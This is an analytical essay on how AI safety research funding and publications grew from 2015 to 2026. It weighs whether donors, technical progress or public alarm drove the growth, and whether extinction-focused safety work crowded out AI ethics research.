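Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants in January 2015, the month of the institute's open letter on beneficial AI. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, most of the money for technical safety research at universities came through the institute. The largest research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. In 2017 the centre estimated the whole field's spending at about $9 million.

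By 2024 AI safety research received about $111 million in grants, according to a table posted with *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, gave $63.6 million, or 57%. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe AI gave about $10 million. The table does not include what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers, so it understates total funding and overstates the foundation's share.

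Newer figures are less complete. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (November 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave around $1 billion to all causes in 2025. The bulletin could not establish how much went to AI safety through unpublished grants, and it warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice. Individual awards still give an idea of the scale. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research group, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. That is over three times the estimate for the entire field in 2017, though the group may spend it over several years.

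In Europe, critics of this spending have a smaller pool of money. The European AI & Society Fund reports in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* that it has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to groups working in the public interest. The imbalance may be smaller in the United States, where ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million in November 2023 for work on AI's present harms, though they did not say over how many years.

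### What set off the growth

Public alarm, technical progress and the beliefs of a few rich donors could each have caused these increases. A donor clearly mattered in 2015, when Musk, who already believed that advanced AI was dangerous, gave money before there was much of a field to spend it on. But his warnings had also made headlines, so even in this case the donor's influence is hard to separate from that of public alarm. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* dates the first burst of technical research directions to 2015–2017, although its chart partly reflects how thoroughly its compiler collected events. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found growth from 2016 and suspect that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason.

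The sharpest rise at the conferences came later, when safety papers went from 160 in 2023 (1.5% of the total) to 580 in 2024 (4.0%). OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the open letters on AI risk followed within weeks, and two governments announced safety institutes that autumn. These events came so close together that it is not possible to tell from the timing what caused the rise.

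In 2020, more than half of AI safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025, about 60% were about attacking, defending, restricting or evaluating models, mostly language models. Highly theoretical work on how an ideal agent would reason, once central to arguments about extinction, fell from 18% of safety papers to under 1%. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so the early percentages are rough. The shift looks more like a response to a new product than to a new fear. ChatGPT and its rivals gave thousands of researchers something they could test cheaply, and companies wanted the faults fixed.

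Donors may still have influenced which research methods were ready when chatbots arrived. Strauss and colleagues trace research on alignment and model testing back to people who worried about existential risk well before the public did. Other researchers could then take up these methods without sharing the worry. AI developers also began to sponsor outside work. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that they set up with philanthropies in late 2023. One of its grants pays for tests of whether AI agents could carry out tasks that lead to large-scale harm, and another pays for tests of cybersecurity risks.

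On this evidence, technical progress best explains what researchers at the conferences studied, and donors' earlier convictions help explain why the field already existed. Public fear may have made safety research look like a respectable career or persuaded governments to fund some of it, but a count of titles and abstracts would not detect either effect.

### The case that ethics research lost out

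Critics argue that talk of extinction took attention and money from research on harms AI is already causing. An opinion article in Scientific American urges policymakers to rely on research into such harms, including heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families, rather than on what it calls the "fantasy" of all-powerful machines. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and that researchers can reduce even that risk by working on present problems.

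Some prominent people have ranked extinction above other concerns. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as surveillance and replied that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explains how such a ranking could direct money. A donor who multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gets a number so large that it outweighs any present injustice. Müller and Spielkamp argue that the two camps cannot cooperate as long as funders reason this way. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety, and add that companies find distant dangers convenient because they don't threaten current profits.

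This explains well why a donor who accepts the calculation would not pay for research on biased hiring software, but it does not show that ethics researchers lost money. A foundation that never supported them had no support to withdraw, and its money might otherwise have gone to malaria nets or pandemic research. Many other funders do not use the calculation.

In late 2023 a researcher who worked in AI governance, and who was closer to the extinction camp, looked for signs that the critics were right. He or she found few:

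- President Biden's executive order on AI that October addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.
- Critics of the industry gained followers on social media at least as fast as before.
- The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021.
- Online searches for extinction risk had no clear statistical effect on searches for most present harms or the groups that fight them.

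Britain's AI safety summit that November was the one exception among the policy events. Three of its four round tables on risks were about subjects related to extinction. The author suggested that an international meeting would naturally choose global dangers, but counted the summit as some evidence for the critics.

The author called each piece of evidence weak. The search data were especially weak because anything that raised interest in both subjects could have hidden a real effect. The analysis also came only months after the open letters, and foundations can take that long to decide on a single grant. Hoes and Gilardi later found that extinction headlines did not make readers much less worried about present harms, but funders, unlike readers, have to divide a grant budget.

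Silva's figures cover two more years and show the same pattern. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025 while the conferences nearly tripled in size, so ethics' share of papers rose overall. Safety's share rose far more, mainly at the general machine learning and language conferences, where it reached 6.4% of papers in 2025, compared with 4.2% for ethics. Critics can still argue that ethics would have grown faster without the extinction letters.

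They may have a stronger case about who does the research. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed more than 100,000 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. They trained a program to recognise sentences about ethical values or social problems, a category that included safety as well as fairness and misinformation. The share of such sentences rose and fell without a clear trend. But teams of only computer scientists and engineers wrote 71% of them in 2024, up from 49% in 2014. The share written by teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 26% to 4%.

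Research on these subjects therefore continued, but people trained to study society did a much smaller share of it. Fear of extinction is an unlikely cause, since the computer scientists' share rose throughout the decade, not just after 2023. Markus and colleagues suggest that computer scientists have become more interested in social questions and that AI research has become more applied.

### The case that attention enlarged the field

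Defenders reply that alarm about AI brings attention and money to every kind of work on its harms. Safety and ethics did grow together, and most of safety's gain came at the expense of ordinary machine learning papers, which nobody in this dispute considers neglected. But both fields would probably have grown even if public alarm had no effect, because more people used AI, it caused more problems, and more researchers studied them.

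A larger field is not necessarily better. In a small pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for good practice. Four reported worst-case results or results under attack, which safety research most needs, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person cannot represent a field, but the complete absence of independent checks is a bad sign. If research is judged by how much it reduces expected harm, a hundred verified papers could be worth more than a thousand unverified ones.

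The two camps also disagree about how large the risks are, and counting papers cannot resolve that. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance will consider 28 papers on catastrophic dangers absurdly few, while someone who puts the chance near zero may object to all of them.

### Data that could separate the two cases

Author names are public, so researchers could track whether individuals changed topics. If talk of extinction displaced ethics work, unusually many people who had published on fairness or privacy should have switched to safety after early 2023. If it enlarged the field instead, most new safety authors should have been general machine learning researchers or students publishing for the first time.

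Funders could also release their records, most usefully the applications they rejected and their budgets before and after 2023. If a foundation cut its ethics grants in the same year it began to fund work on extinction, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. Researchers could also look for donors whose fortunes suddenly rose or fell for reasons unrelated to AI. If the number of safety papers in the areas they supported rose and fell with the money, while public alarm stayed the same, the donors' views would be a better explanation than public alarm.

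Researchers could test whether public fear affects safety research by comparing regions. Language models became available in much of the world at nearly the same time, but news coverage differed. Existential threats appeared in 9% of the European articles that Allaham and colleagues studied and were rarest in African ones. If fear drives research, the share of papers on safety should have risen most where the coverage was heaviest, after allowing for where the AI companies and their main donors are.
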